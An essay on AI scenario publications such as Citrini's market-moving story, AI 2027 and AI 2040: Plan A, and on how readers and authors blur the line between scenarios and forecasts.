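The post came out on a Sunday and, according to the Israeli site Kikar HaShabbat's *הדו"ח הוויראלי גרם טלטלה* (2026), had more than 22 million views on X. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1%, a fund of software companies fell by 4.8%, and DoorDash and American Express each fell by more than 6.5%, The Edge Singapore reports. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

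Citrini's story can't have caused all of that day's falls in share prices. IBM had its worst day since October 2000 after Anthropic posted about using its Claude models to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) describes the day as the latest in a series of sell-offs that began when Anthropic released new tools on January 30. The falls in DoorDash and American Express are better evidence of Citrini's influence, because the story had described trouble for food delivery and credit card companies, as The Edge Singapore notes.

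Even those falls don't show that investors mistook the story for a forecast. Suppose they thought there was a 2% chance that AI agents would destroy 80% of DoorDash's value, and the story raised that to 10%. The shares would then fall 6.5%, though investors would still think the disaster unlikely. A 1% fall in the whole market would take a rise of less than three percentage points in the chance of a 38% crash. Investors who believed Citrini's numbers would have sold far more. Some may have sold only because they expected others to.

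Citrini's story probably moved investors because it described a new way to reach high unemployment, not because the outcome was severe. Its 10.2% unemployment rate is almost the same as the 10% in the Federal Reserve's recession scenario for 2026. An investor can learn from the new path even if she reads the story's label carefully.

Some responses did treat the story as a forecast. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal based on current economic data. Such data can show that the crisis hasn't started or that a step in the argument looks weak, but not that the crisis won't happen in 2028. Still, Citrini left readers to supply their own probabilities, so Citadel could reasonably tell them that theirs were too high. Kikar HaShabbat quotes the economist Claudia Sahm, who objected that such a slump would bring extensive government intervention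 rather than a spontaneous collapse. Her objection applies whether the story is a forecast or a warning, because a warning that leaves out the likely response exaggerates the danger.

Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Announcers occasionally reminded listeners that it was a drama, but Krugman says thousands panicked anyway. Historians have questioned how widespread the panic was. Listeners who tuned in late could have missed the reminders, just as people who see a screenshot of Citrini's memo on social media can miss its preface.

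At least a small amount of coverage still presented the British scenarios as scenarios. The Londonderry Chamber of Commerce told local businesses that the report was meant for testing decisions and contained no predictions. Global Government Forum's headline was *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Both are specialist outlets whose readers might use the report, and nobody stood to lose money by misreading it.

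The titles may also have led readers to mistake scenarios for forecasts. A journalist who repeats the title *AI Scenarios 2030* tells readers that it contains scenarios, whereas *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* and *AI 2027* each name a year and leave the explanation to the text. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, is a better title because "plan" at least suggests a proposal.

### Changing the purpose afterwards

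Authors can also confuse readers by describing the same work differently to different people. After the markets fell, Shah told Bloomberg Television that he and Citrini had written a scenario, not a forecast. But according to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*, he also predicted that AI could cut white-collar employment by 5% within 18 months and suggested that governments consider taxing windfall gains from AI.

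His views are consistent with each other. If about half of American workers have white-collar jobs and nobody who lost one found another, his prediction would raise unemployment from 4.6% to about 7%, well short of the 10.2% in the story. Viewers could have used that difference to judge how much worse the scenario was than what he expected. Without the arithmetic, they might have thought he was as confident in the severe scenario as he was in his prediction.

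It is worse when an author waits to see what happens before deciding whether a scenario was a forecast or a thought experiment. Suppose she publishes ten scenarios on unrelated subjects, each with a 10% chance of coming true. There is a 65% chance that at least one does. If she then calls the successes forecasts and the failures thought experiments, her record will look perfect, and no outcome can count against her.

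Alexander comes a little close to this when he writes that *AI 2027*, which he helped write, predicted the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. He doesn't mention its misses there, but Lifland and Kokotajlo had already published them when they graded its predictions for 2025. So they treated it as a forecast whether its predictions were right or wrong.

Plan A discusses how to divide up the galaxies only in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander says its authors cut this material from the main text because they worried that it would put off policymakers in Washington. They haven't hidden it, but an official who reads only the main text could endorse the plan without realising how strange a future its authors expect to follow.
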